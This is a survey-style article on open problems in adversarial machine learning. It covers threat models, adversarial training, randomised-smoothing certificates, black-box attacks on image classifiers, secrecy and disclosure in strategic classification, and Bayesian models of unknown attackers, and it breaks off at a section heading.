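# Open problems in adversarial learning: incomplete information, confidence in predictions, and validating robust models

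## The standard problem and what it takes for granted

Adversarial learning is the study of models whose inputs may come from someone who wants the models to fail. Its first problems came from computer security. A spam filter learns from old email which words indicate spam, and a malware detector learns from known programs which features indicate harmful code. Spammers and malware writers can see what gets through and change what they send. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out that essentially all data-mining algorithms assume the source of the data is independent of what the data miner does. Spam violates that assumption because spammers adapt to the filter, whose performance can drop soon after release.

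One of the most common tricks for evading a spam filter, inserting or appending words typical of legitimate email, needs no mathematics. Lowd and Meek studied it in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. The filter combines the evidence from all the words, so enough harmless ones can outweigh the words that suggest spam. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2018 history of the field, describes what came next. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside attached images, and filter makers responded with software that reads text from images. Spammers then covered the images with random noise, similar to the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep spam programs out, and filter makers turned to classifiers that used visual features.

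The subject reached a much larger audience from 2014, when researchers found that deep neural networks (models built from many layers of simple units) mislabel photographs after changes too small for a person to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed one network's label for a photograph by moving each pixel value by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Biggio and Roli object to dating the field from these results, because researchers working on spam had started ten years earlier and had already seen many of the same phenomena.

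All of these are evasion attacks, which cause a trained model to make a wrong prediction by changing its input. Poisoning attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data, are a separate subject.

### Threat models

Calling a model "robust" means little without specifying the attacker. A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In a threat model for a spam filter, the spammer might want one message delivered, know which words the filter uses but not their weights, and be able to add up to twenty words but not delete any.

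Attacks are classified by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its trained parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send the model inputs and see its outputs, or else develops the attack on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the target. Biggio and Roli warn that "black-box" does not mean the attacker knows nothing. Someone attacking a malware detector, for example, has to know at least roughly which features it uses. If the detector analyses what a program does when it runs, inserting code that never runs will not change the verdict.

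### The attacker's problem and the defender's

Most of the field works from two formulas. Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, gives the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{\delta:\; c(\delta)\le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\, y_T\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $\delta$ is the change, $f$ is the model with learned parameters $\theta$, and $y_T$ is the label the attacker wants. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the model's output is from that label, so a small loss means success for the attacker. The cost function $c$ assigns a value to the change, and the budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest value allowed. An attacker who wants any error, rather than a particular one, maximises the loss on the true label.

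The limit on the attacker's changes defines the perturbation set, the set of changed inputs that the attacker is assumed to be able to produce from a given input. For images, the usual choice lets the attacker change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, which is a bound in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Another common choice bounds the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, measured in the $\ell_2$ norm.

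The same formula fits people with no hostile purpose. A college applicant who pays for test preparation, for example, changes features at a cost to get a better result from a decision rule. Researchers call learning under these conditions strategic classification. Vorobeychik finds that nearly all its common versions are mathematically identical to the security problem, except for the cost functions that researchers in each field prefer.

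The defender has to choose $\theta$ before the attack comes, and so prepares for the worst change in the set:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\delta:\; c(\delta)\le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on each training example $x_i$ with its true label $y_i$. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the loss after the attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) built their work on deep networks around this min-max problem and traced its form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who was writing around 1940. The formulation is attractive because it specifies a class of attacks in advance. If the worst-case loss on an input is small enough, no perturbation in the set can change the predicted label, whichever search algorithm the attacker uses.

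### A worked example

A classifier with two features might compute the score $2x_1 - x_2$ and label an input positive when the score is above zero. The input $(1, 0.5)$ scores 1.5.

Suppose the attacker may move each feature by up to $\varepsilon$. The attacker does the most damage by lowering $x_1$ by $\varepsilon$, which takes $2\varepsilon$ off the score, and raising $x_2$ by $\varepsilon$, which takes off another $\varepsilon$. The score falls by $3\varepsilon$ in all, where 3 is the sum of the absolute weights. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the attacker reaches $(0.6, 0.9)$, where the score is still positive at 0.3. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the attacker reaches $(0.4, 1.1)$, where the score is −0.3. The label can flip once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.5.

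With two features, the attack needs a change of half a unit, which is large for an input of this size. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why small changes are enough for images. If a linear model has $n$ features and the average absolute weight is $m$, an attacker who changes each feature by $\varepsilon$ can shift the score by $\varepsilon m n$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the shift grows with the number of features. With 10,000 features and an average weight of 0.01, changing every feature by 0.05 shifts the score by 5. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less because its effects mostly cancel, whereas the attacker chooses each change to move the score in the same direction.

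One test used a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images after a worst-case change of 0.25 per pixel.

An attacker can use a deep network's gradient in place of the single list of weights that a linear model has. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the input changes. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel up or down by $\varepsilon$, according to the sign of the gradient. This is exactly the worst change for a linear model and only an approximation for a deep network, but it was good enough in their tests that a network trained on handwritten digits mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

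### Adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a model on the worst changed inputs that an attack algorithm can find inside the perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, an attack algorithm that repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps.

1. Take a batch of training examples with their labels.
2. Start each example from a random point inside its perturbation set.
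3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every feature a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the result has left the perturbation set, replace it with the nearest point inside. Go back to step 3 a set number of times.
5. Update the model's parameters to lower the loss on the changed examples, keeping the original labels.
6. Take the next batch and attack again from scratch, because the model has changed and the old attacks may no longer be the worst ones.

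One update of the two-feature classifier shows the effect. Suppose the true label is positive, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, and the attacker has a budget of 0.4, so the worst input is $(0.6, 0.9)$. One gradient step of size 1 on that input moves the weights from $(2, -1)$ to about $(2.26, -0.62)$. The predicted label of the original input $(1, 0.5)$ now stays the same for any $\varepsilon$ up to 0.68, compared with 0.5 before. The same step on the unchanged input would have moved the weights to about $(2.18, -0.91)$ and raised the limit to 0.56. Ordinary training also helps a little here, but training on the attacked input does more to shrink the weight that the attacker was exploiting.

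On real images, the gains were large but left much room for improvement. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network classified 87.3% of unchanged test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Under a 20-step white-box attack, it classified 45.8% correctly. These 2017 figures are now of historical interest, but they are an early example of robustness coming with some loss of accuracy on unchanged images.

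The 45.8% may also overstate the network's robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs classified correctly under every change in the perturbation set. Experimenters cannot try every change, so they measure accuracy under one attack, and a better attack could lower the figure. The same network scored 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method, which takes only a single step.

Mądry and colleagues argued that their attack was close to the best available. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This is decent evidence about gradient attacks, but they conceded that it could not exclude rare points of much higher loss. The justification for their training method is also incomplete. A theorem of optimisation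 justifies updating the model at the worst-case input, but it requires a smooth loss and an exact worst case. Neither condition holds for deep networks, although the loss still fell during training.

### Certificates

A certificate closes the gap for one input at a time by proving that the prediction stays the same for every change up to a stated size. The arithmetic above already provides one for the two-feature classifier, because it covers every possible attack with $\varepsilon$ below 0.5. Nobody can do that arithmetic directly for a large network.

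Randomised smoothing gets around the difficulty by certifying a different classifier, one built on top of the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of the input, add independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every feature of every copy, run all the copies through the network and take a majority vote. The winner of the vote is the smoothed classifier's answer. With two classes, if the network gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability $p$, then the answer cannot change for any shift of the input shorter than

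$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and distance is the straight-line kind. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The proof finds the worst case among all networks that give the winning label to a noisy copy of the input with probability $p$. When the attacker shifts the input, the noisy copies shift with it, and some cross into the region where the network gives the other label. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst case is a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, where a shift of length $d$ lowers the probability from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$. For every real network with the same $p$, the probability after the shift is at least this high. In the numerical example, a shift of 0.32 lowers the bound from 0.9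 to 0.74, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to one half, where the vote is tied.

We can check the formula by hand on the linear example. The straight-line distance from $(1, 0.5)$ to the boundary is $1.5/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.67. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ leaves the score positive with probability 0.91, and the formula converts that probability into a radius of 0.67. Cohen and colleagues prove that the radius always equals the distance for a linear classifier. The 0.67 is larger than the earlier 0.5 only because it measures the length of the whole change, while the 0.5 measures the largest change to any single feature. A radius certified in one measure does not necessarily hold in another.

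In practice $p$ is unknown for a neural network, so the method uses a cautious lower bound estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per photograph from the ImageNet collection, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 correctly classified 67% of clean ImageNet photographs, and 49% with a certificate of at least that radius. At a radius of 3 the certified share was 12%. These guarantees cover small changes, since a radius of 1 is enough to change a single pixel value by its full range, or a thousand of them by 8 steps out of 255.

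### Four assumptions

The min-max problem is precise because it fixes several things in advance that a real defender may not know, or may not want fixed.

The standard problem assumes that the attacker knows the model, since the inner maximisation uses the model's actual parameters. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called perfect knowledge of the classifier an unrealistic assumption and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to beat it. The argument for keeping the assumption is that it gives the worst case, because for a given perturbation set, an attacker who knows less cannot do more harm than one who knows everything. The drawback is that the defender may be preparing for an opponent who does not exist. On the CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues, a seven-step attack left accuracy at 50.0% when the attacker had the network itself, and at 64.2% when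 the attacker had to work from a separately trained copy. Researchers disagree about whether a defender may count on those 14 points.

**The defender knows the perturbation set.** The defender has to specify $c$ and $\varepsilon$ before training starts. Mądry and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and then attacked it with changes of other sizes. Accuracy held up to 0.3 and fell sharply for slightly larger changes. The training objective covers only changes inside the set, so it does not guarantee robustness to any others.

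**Only the label matters.** Robust accuracy measures only whether the model's labels are right. But many systems also report how confident they are, and people act on that number. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers often summarize the mismatch as the expected calibration error. A model may also be allowed to reject an input, giving no label so that, for instance, a person can look at it instead. Adversarial training can improve the labels and leave the confidence misleading. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on their own attack, its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the ones it still got wrong was 81.4%. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker could also exploit rejection by nudging an input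 until the smoothed classifier's vote is nearly tied, which forces it to abstain without producing a wrong label.

**The standard problem assumes a realistic cost function.** Lowd and Meek used a linear cost in their spam work, where each unit of change in a feature adds a fixed amount set for that feature. Image researchers mostly use the norms described above. Vorobeychik calls all the common choices highly stylised. In malware, for example, a change that is small under the norm is useless to the attacker if it stops the program from working. An error in the cost function is harder to notice than a weak attack or a faulty proof, because every later calculation can be correct but apply to the wrong set of changes.

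While researchers were still developing the standard problem, they knew that it left these matters open. Vorobeychik and Kantarcioglu (2018) end *Adversarial Machine Learning*, their textbook on attacks and defences, with "The Road Ahead", a chapter on issues they think warrant further research. Its sections are "Beyond robust optimization", "Incomplete information", "Confidence in predictions", "Randomization", "Multiple learners" and "Models and validation". Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) also list open problems in *Adversarial Machine Learning Challenges*, the last chapter of another textbook. The earlier chapters of that book include attackers with limited information and capabilities.

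Three of the 2018 headings correspond closely to the assumptions above. Incomplete information covers both an attacker who cannot see the model and a defender who cannot list the possible attacks. Confidence in predictions becomes a problem when someone uses more of the output than the label. The heading on models and validation concerns whether the modeled attacker resembles real ones. A better solution to the min-max problem cannot settle this, because the cost function is an input to that problem.

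## Whether a defence may rely on what the attacker does not know

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography since 1883, the designer of a secure system should assume that the enemy knows how it works and keep only the key secret. A leaked key does limited harm because it is much easier to replace than a whole design. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) apply the principle to classifiers in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*. They accept that hiding everything about the features and the model would ideally give complete security, but note that this relies on the kind of obscurity Kerckhoffs warned against.

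It is less clear what a classifier's key would be. The learned parameters are the obvious candidate because the defender can replace them by retraining, but a retrained model tends to make similar mistakes. On the CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues, an attack prepared on a separately trained copy lowered accuracy more than half as much as a direct attack did. Stealing one version of a model therefore helps an attacker prepare attacks on the next.

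The opposing view, which comes mostly from strategic classification, is that a defender can take people's ignorance into account and even influence it by choosing what to publish. Loan applicants and job candidates usually do not know the rule that decides their case, so a lender who assumes they do may plan for the wrong behaviour.

### Attacking a model without having it

An attacker who can send inputs to a model can learn from its answers. For example, an attacker who sees only labels can find the boundary of the earlier two-feature classifier, whose score is $2x_1 - x_2$. Starting from the positive input $(1, 0.5)$, the attacker lowers $x_1$ until the label flips at $(0.25, 0.5)$, then returns to the start and raises $x_2$ until it flips at $(1, 2)$. The boundary is the straight line through these two points. A binary search locates each crossing to within a thousandth in about a dozen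 queries. If the classifier also returns its score, three queries are enough: one at the starting point and one after a small change to each feature.

Large networks are harder to recover, but an attacker does not need the whole network. A query attack tries changes to one input and keeps those that lower the model's score for the correct label. If the model returns only labels, the attack uses them to follow the decision boundary instead.

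An attacker can prepare a transfer attack without querying the target, using a substitute model that they train or download. The attack often works on the target as well because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries. Hybrid attacks use several substitutes and weight each one according to the target's outputs.

Sethi and colleagues point out that probing a system requires only the access an ordinary user has. A defender can limit the number of queries but cannot block them all without shutting down the service.

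### What each kind of knowledge is worth

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, sorted what an attacker might know into four categories: the model, the data, the training procedure and any added defence. Within the model category, for example, parameters rank above scores and scores above labels, because an attacker who has the parameters can compute the scores, and one who has the scores can compute the labels. Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 recent papers on attacks against image classifiers, narrowed them to twenty, and compared the published success rates according to what the attacker knew.

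The results for undefended networks on ImageNet were as follows. The rates include the roughly a quarter of images that these networks get wrong without any attack.

| What the attacker has | Images misclassified under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels returned for queries | 99% |
| Scores returned for queries | 98% |
| Training data and training procedure, but no access to the model | 72% to 93% (three attacks) |
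| The model's parameters | 97% to 100% |

Query access alone was enough to make an undefended network useless. The third row is more surprising, because these attackers had no access to the target itself. They trained substitutes on the target's training data, and the best of these attacks came close to the white-box ones. A fourth managed only 19%, on a single network, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum set it aside. On CIFAR10, a substitute attack with the training data reached 93% on average, while one with only unrelated data reached 47%. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that knowing the data and the training procedure can largely make up for not knowing the model. They also complain that papers on transfer attacks often assume this knowledge without listing it in the threat model.

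This matters for secrecy because many models learn from public data by published methods. If a company keeps its parameters secret but trains on a standard dataset, the parameters may be less useful to an attacker than the data, which is already public.

The comparison has weaknesses, as its authors acknowledge, because the figures come from different papers that used different attack algorithms, target networks and limits on the change. The CIFAR10 attack that lacked the training data also used a different algorithm and targeted a custom model, so the gap between 93% and 47% is not due to the data alone.

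The result for defended networks needs more caution. Fenaux and Kerschbaum report that a substitute attack on defended CIFAR10 networks scored about as well as white-box attacks did, but the two kinds of attack faced different networks. The similar scores probably reflect that difference more than what the attackers knew. Four of the five targets of the substitute attack used an older defence that trains the network on attacks made against other models. The fifth used the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, where the attack raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%. The white-box attacks, on a set of stronger networks, raised the error rate from about 13% to 42%.

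### Black-box attacks on strong defences

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) noticed that researchers were mostly testing new black-box attacks on weak or undefended models. In *RobustBlack*, they tested fourteen such attacks on nine defended ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. They used 5,000 images and let the attacker change each colour value by at most 4 out of 255. They counted an attack on an image as successful only if it changed the model's answer.

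Ordinary adversarial training was enough to stop most of the attacks. TREMBA, a hybrid attack, succeeded on 89.6% of images against a standard ResNet-50 network and on 3.6% against an adversarially trained one. The best attack on the adversarially trained network was Square, which relies entirely on queries and makes random square-shaped changes to the image, and it succeeded on 16%.

The stronger defences did better still. Against Swin-L, the top-ranked model, Square succeeded on 8.7% of images and no other black-box attack reached 2%. AutoAttack, the standard test of white-box robustness, succeeded on 26%. Models that did better against AutoAttack also tended to do better against black-box attacks, although the trend flattened among the best four of the nine models.

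These numbers support both sides of the argument. A defender who follows Kerckhoffs's principle and trains against a fully informed attacker is also protected from less informed ones. But the difference between 26% and 8.7% suggests that keeping the parameters secret helps protect even a very good model.

That advantage may not last, because every published defence adds to the public models that attackers can practise on. In a further experiment, Djilani and colleagues replaced the attackers' ordinary substitutes with robust models that anyone can download. Against Swin-L, the success rate of BASES, another hybrid attack, rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, and that of a transfer attack called GHOST rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. The attackers had better substitutes but no new information about Swin-L.

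The choice of substitute also shows how much an attacker gains from knowing which defence the target uses. Against an undefended target, robust substitutes made the attacks less effective by 35 percentage points on average. None of the papers that Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected gave the attacker this information, so their survey could not measure its value. The information is hard to keep secret, because there are only a few common kinds of defence and an attacker can try a substitute for each.

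One of the nine defences shows how a white-box ranking can mislead. It blends a robust network with an ordinary one to recover some accuracy on unchanged images. It ranked second against AutoAttack, but several black-box attacks were more effective against it than against older models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect this is because the ordinary network resembles the substitute models that attackers normally use. They also cite earlier work on systems that secretly alter each image before classifying it. Attackers who did not know about this preprocessing were about seven times less effective, but attacks that accounted for it bypassed it easily.

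### When secrecy hurts the defender

Secrecy works differently in lending than in image classification, because a loan applicant wants approval and sometimes deserves it, whereas someone attacking an image classifier wants it to make an error. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender who expects applicants to game the rule, sets a stricter rule to compensate, and keeps it secret. Applicants estimate the rule from the outcomes of people they know. The "price of opacity" is the lender's error rate when applicants respond to their estimate, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule. If the price is positive, the lender would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

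Hiding the rule can cause many more errors even when applicants' estimate of it is nearly perfect. In one of the paper's settings, each applicant has a single score drawn from a standard normal distribution, and those with scores above 0 are qualified. Applicants value acceptance enough to raise their score by up to 2, so the lender sets the pass mark at 2, which only the qualified can reach. If everyone knows the mark, the lender makes no mistakes.

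If applicants believe the mark is 1.99 when it is 2, everyone between 0 and 1.99 moves up to exactly 1.99, and the lender rejects them all. These applicants are qualified and make up about 48% of the population. An overestimate of the same size does almost no harm, because people aim for 2.01 and pass. In the simulation by Ghalme and colleagues, the price of opacity was about 0.5 when applicants had seen only a few outcomes. It levelled off near 0.3 after they had seen about 100, when their estimates were already very good.

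The example assumes that applicants do the bare minimum. An applicant who left a small margin for error would avoid most of the damage, so 0.3 is probably too pessimistic for real applicants. The effect was smaller but still present with data on 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper. With simulated applicants, secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen few outcomes and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. Among qualified applicants whom the lender would have approved under an open rule, it rejected roughly half when they had little information, so people with few connections did worst.

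The lender's mistake here is to keep the rule secret while assuming that applicants know it. Ghalme and colleagues prove that a lender who knows how applicants form their estimates of the rule can learn a good one in much the usual way. Hiding the rule makes it harder for the lender to know how applicants will respond, so secrecy is useful only to a defender who can predict what people will believe.

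### Releasing part of the truth

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* gives the defender that ability. In the model of Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) (a different Cohen from the one who worked on randomised smoothing), everyone starts with the same prior, a probability for each classifier that the learner might be using. The learner has fixed a classifier $h$ and publishes a set $H$ that must contain it. People rule out everything outside $H$, rescale the remaining probabilities, and change their features from $x$ to whichever $x'$ maximises

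$$\Pr_{h' \sim \pi|_H}\big[h'(x') = 1\big] - c(x, x')$$

where $\pi|_H$ is the rescaled prior, $h'(x') = 1$ means acceptance and $c$ is the cost of the change.

Their simplest example has two types of person. Type A is qualified and makes up two thirds of the population. Type B is not qualified, but can pass for type A at a cost of 0.75, while type A can pass for type B at a cost of 2. People believe three classifiers are equally likely: the first accepts only those who look like type A, the second accepts only those who look like type B, and the third accepts nobody. The learner uses the first.

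If the learner reveals that it is using this classifier, a B who imitates A gains 1 at a cost of 0.75. All the Bs do so, the classifier accepts them, and accuracy is two thirds. If the learner reveals only that it is using the first or the second classifier, each has probability one half. A B who stays put then expects 0.5, while one who imitates A expects $0.5 - 0.75 = -0.25$. The As and Bs all stay as they are, so the classifier labels everyone correctly.

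This shows that partial disclosure can beat full disclosure, but complete silence would have worked equally well, since the Bs would have stayed put then too. A second example from the same paper, with one small addition, shows why a learner might want to disclose something. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, people are qualified from 1.9 upwards, and raising a score by some amount costs that amount. The learner uses a pass mark of 2. If people know this, everyone above 1 moves up to 2 and accuracy is 55%. If they instead believe the mark is 1.8 with 90% probability and 2 with 10%, only those above 1.9 find it worth moving up to 2 for the last 10% chance of passing, so accuracy is 100%.

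Suppose a rumour leads people to give half of their total belief to a pass mark of 0.5 and keep the other half in the same proportions as before. They now expect the last step up to 2 to improve their chances by only 5%, so a qualified person at 1.92 will not move the remaining 0.08, and the learner wrongly rejects that person. The learner restores perfect accuracy by truthfully ruling out 0.5, which helps qualified people pass without helping anyone else.

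The model relies on the strong assumption that the learner knows what people believe. Even then, finding the best set to release is NP-hard for arbitrary priors, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Cohen and colleagues give efficient solutions for the case where each person has a single score and considers every pass mark in some range equally likely.

Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, remove the prior. Their learner also publishes a set containing the true classifier, but people assign no probabilities to its members. Instead, people plan for the worst case and change their features only if every classifier in the set would then accept them. In their example, a firm announces that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, but not both. A candidate who wants to be sure of passing has to prepare for both, which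 takes less effort for those who are already good at them.

Such a set of classifiers can improve accuracy as well as discourage gaming. A linear classifier has a straight boundary, but the region that several linear classifiers all accept can have corners. People move only if they can reach that region, so the learner can use decoys to separate those who end up accepted from the rest with a bent boundary. On artificial data with a bent true boundary, the best published linear classifier reached 88.4% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 94.5% with one decoy and 99.2% with two. Under total secrecy this gain would be lost, because nobody would move and the boundary would stay straight.

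The decoys have to be limited, because a learner free to choose any set could publish its classifier together with the exact opposite, which would be truthful but give people nothing to act on. Hikri and Rosenfeld therefore include a regulator who restricts the size or variety of the set. They also track social burden, the average cost to a qualified person of ensuring acceptance. For a fixed classifier, extra decoys can only raise this burden. When the learner could choose the classifier and decoys together, however, the burden in one simulation first fell and then rose moderately as the permitted number of classifiers grew. A regulator who cared about applicants would therefore choose an intermediate limit.

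### Publishing everything except the draw

Both of these schemes protect a single fixed classifier, so each decision reveals a little about it to anyone who learns the outcome. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) removes that weakness. The learner publishes several classifiers and the probability of using each, then draws one at random for each decision. The draw is the only secret and the learner replaces it every time, so it meets Kerckhoffs's requirement for a key better than the parameters do. Randomised defences also arise as equilibria in games between detectors and attackers.

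Suppose that acceptance is worth 2 to an applicant, that satisfying either of two rules costs 1.5, and that satisfying both costs more than 2. If the lender uses one published rule, the applicant satisfies it and gains 0.5. Now suppose the lender picks one of the two rules at random, with equal probability, and keeps the choice secret. Satisfying one rule still costs 1.5 but gives only a half chance of acceptance, which is worth 1, so the applicant does not try. If satisfying one rule costs less than 1, applicants still do it, but they succeed only half the time.

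Randomising helps when most of the people it discourages are unqualified. With pairs of decision trees, Geary and Gouk found accuracy gains of 13, 8 and 15 percentage points on data about card fraud, credit and house prices, at the gaming costs where the gain was largest. The gain disappeared when gaming costs were very low or very high. Randomising also means that two people with identical features may get different answers, which many would consider unfair, and the public has to trust that the lender really makes the draw.

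### Whether the ignorance lasts

Most of the disagreement is about how much attackers learn from repeated contact with the model. A defender can exploit their ignorance if it lasts, but if they learn quickly, a defence that relies on it works no better than it would if the model were public.

A 2026 revision of the paper by Geary and Gouk tests this directly. Simulated applicants arrive one at a time, respond to what the group currently believes, and report the outcome to everyone, with 5% of the reports wrong. On the fraud data, a hidden fixed tree was at first at least as accurate as the published random mixture. Within 100 reports, its accuracy had dropped to what it would have been if the tree were public, which was below the mixture's, and the mixture stayed ahead. On the other two datasets, the hidden tree had a larger initial lead, which it also lost.

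Hikri and Rosenfeld's disclosure scheme held up better at first. Applicants who move only when acceptance is certain never produce an outcome that distinguishes the candidate classifiers, and on two of the three datasets the group learned nothing from watching. Once applicants had a 5% chance of deliberately testing a doubtful case, the group worked out which tree was in use, and hiding it no longer helped.

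Learning is probably harder than the figure of 100 reports suggests, because these applicants knew that the true tree was one of at most six. The Prosper applicants had to estimate the rule from scratch, and were still making costly mistakes after 4,096 observations. But their ignorance hurt the lender, so this result gives little support for relying on secrecy. Secrecy helps the defender only if people remain ignorant in a way the defender can predict.

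The evidence differs by application. Direct measurements on image classifiers that answer public queries show that secrecy gives an undefended model almost no protection. It still makes known attacks on a well-defended model less successful, but this benefit shrinks as better substitute models become public.

Randomising is less useful for spam and malware filters, which are under constant attack, because attackers can easily keep trying. A message that gets through half the time has a 97% chance of getting through at least once in five tries. Sethi and colleagues suggest a more modest use of secrecy, in which the defender expects attackers to beat the filter eventually. If the filter checks every informative feature, attackers learn to imitate legitimate traffic completely. Leaving some features out makes the filter easier to beat, but attackers do not learn what legitimate traffic looks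 like on those features. The defender can then use the omitted features to detect the attack and retrain, so they need to stay secret only until the first successful attack.

Exams and interviews are at the other extreme. The coding firm has to keep its secret only until the interview, and it can choose a new one next year.

Lending is the hardest case to judge. Each applicant sees few decisions, but people share them. Ghalme and colleagues mention a campaign in Germany that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, the country's secret credit score. The lending experiments described here all simulate applicants' behaviour, even when they use real financial records. A study of how accurately actual borrowers can predict a secret score, and how fast they improve as they pool results, would do more than another simulation to show whether lenders can rely on secrecy.

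## Treating the unknown attacker as a probability distribution

Defenders also lack information. A bank learns which card payments were fraudulent, but not what each thief wanted, what the stolen goods sold for or how much work the theft took. The min-max problem assumes that the attacker wants whatever hurts the defender most, so the defender can solve it without knowing these things. The alternative is to list the plausible attackers, give each a probability, and choose the model with the lowest expected loss.

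The best argument for treating the unknown attacker as a probability distribution is that planning for the worst case has large downsides, and legitimate users bear many of them. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) gives the example of a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details and an email provider that wants to catch spam with almost no false alarms. Their goals conflict but are not exact opposites. A min-max defender assumes they are, and may block customers to stop attacks that no real fraudster would find worth making.

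*Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) gives the learner and the attacker separate goals, but assumes that the learner knows the attacker's costs exactly. Guo and colleagues object that a security company can hardly know exactly what its attackers earn.

### Attacker types and Bayesian equilibrium

To handle incomplete information in games, John Harsanyi proposed in 1967 treating a player's private information as a "type". Each attacker type is a possible attacker with its own gains and costs. The attacker knows its own type, but the defender has only a prior over the types. *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade et al., 2013) brought this idea to adversarial learning.

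Their learner predicts a number, such as a spam score, with a linear model $w$. In the simplest version, the attacker replaces an input $x$ with the $\bar x$ that minimises

$$c\,(w^\top \bar x - z)^2 + \|\bar x - x\|^2$$

where $z$ is the prediction the attacker wants. The second term is the cost of altering the input. The weight $c$ measures how much the attacker cares about the target, and the learner has only a prior over it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the attack moves the prediction from $w^\top x$ to

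$$\frac{w^\top x + c\|w\|^2 z}{1 + c\|w\|^2}$$

This is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the attacker's target.

In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each attacker type makes its best change given the model, and the learner chooses the model with the lowest expected loss given those changes, weighting the types by the prior. Großhans and colleagues found conditions under which there is exactly one such equilibrium. If there were several, the learner would not know which one the attacker was playing. Their conditions covered only squared losses like the one above, and Guo and colleagues extended them to other smooth convex losses, including the logistic loss common in spam filtering.

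When the attacker can be one of a finite number of types, an algorithm from Guo and colleagues finds the equilibrium in small steps. At each step it draws a type from the prior, adjusts the model to do better against that type's current attack, and adjusts that attack to do better against the model. Under a fairly strong condition on how the two sides' losses interact, the expected squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

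Replacing the prior with the average attacker would be simpler, but it can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose $\|w\| = 1$, the honest prediction is 1 and the target is 0, so the prediction after the attack is $1/(1+c)$. If $c$ is equally likely to be 0 or 9, the prediction is either 1 or 0.1, and averages 0.55. An attacker with the average weight, $c = 4.5$, would produce 0.18.

Guo and colleagues saw the same effect on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails. They trained on 500 emails, tested on another 500, and drew the attackers' weights from the prior. A model built for the average attacker did fairly well when the prior was narrow and badly when it was wide. A model trained on the whole prior had lower error. But the test attackers came from the same prior that the learner used, so the experiment measures the value of a correct prior without testing a way to find one.

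### A classification game with two types

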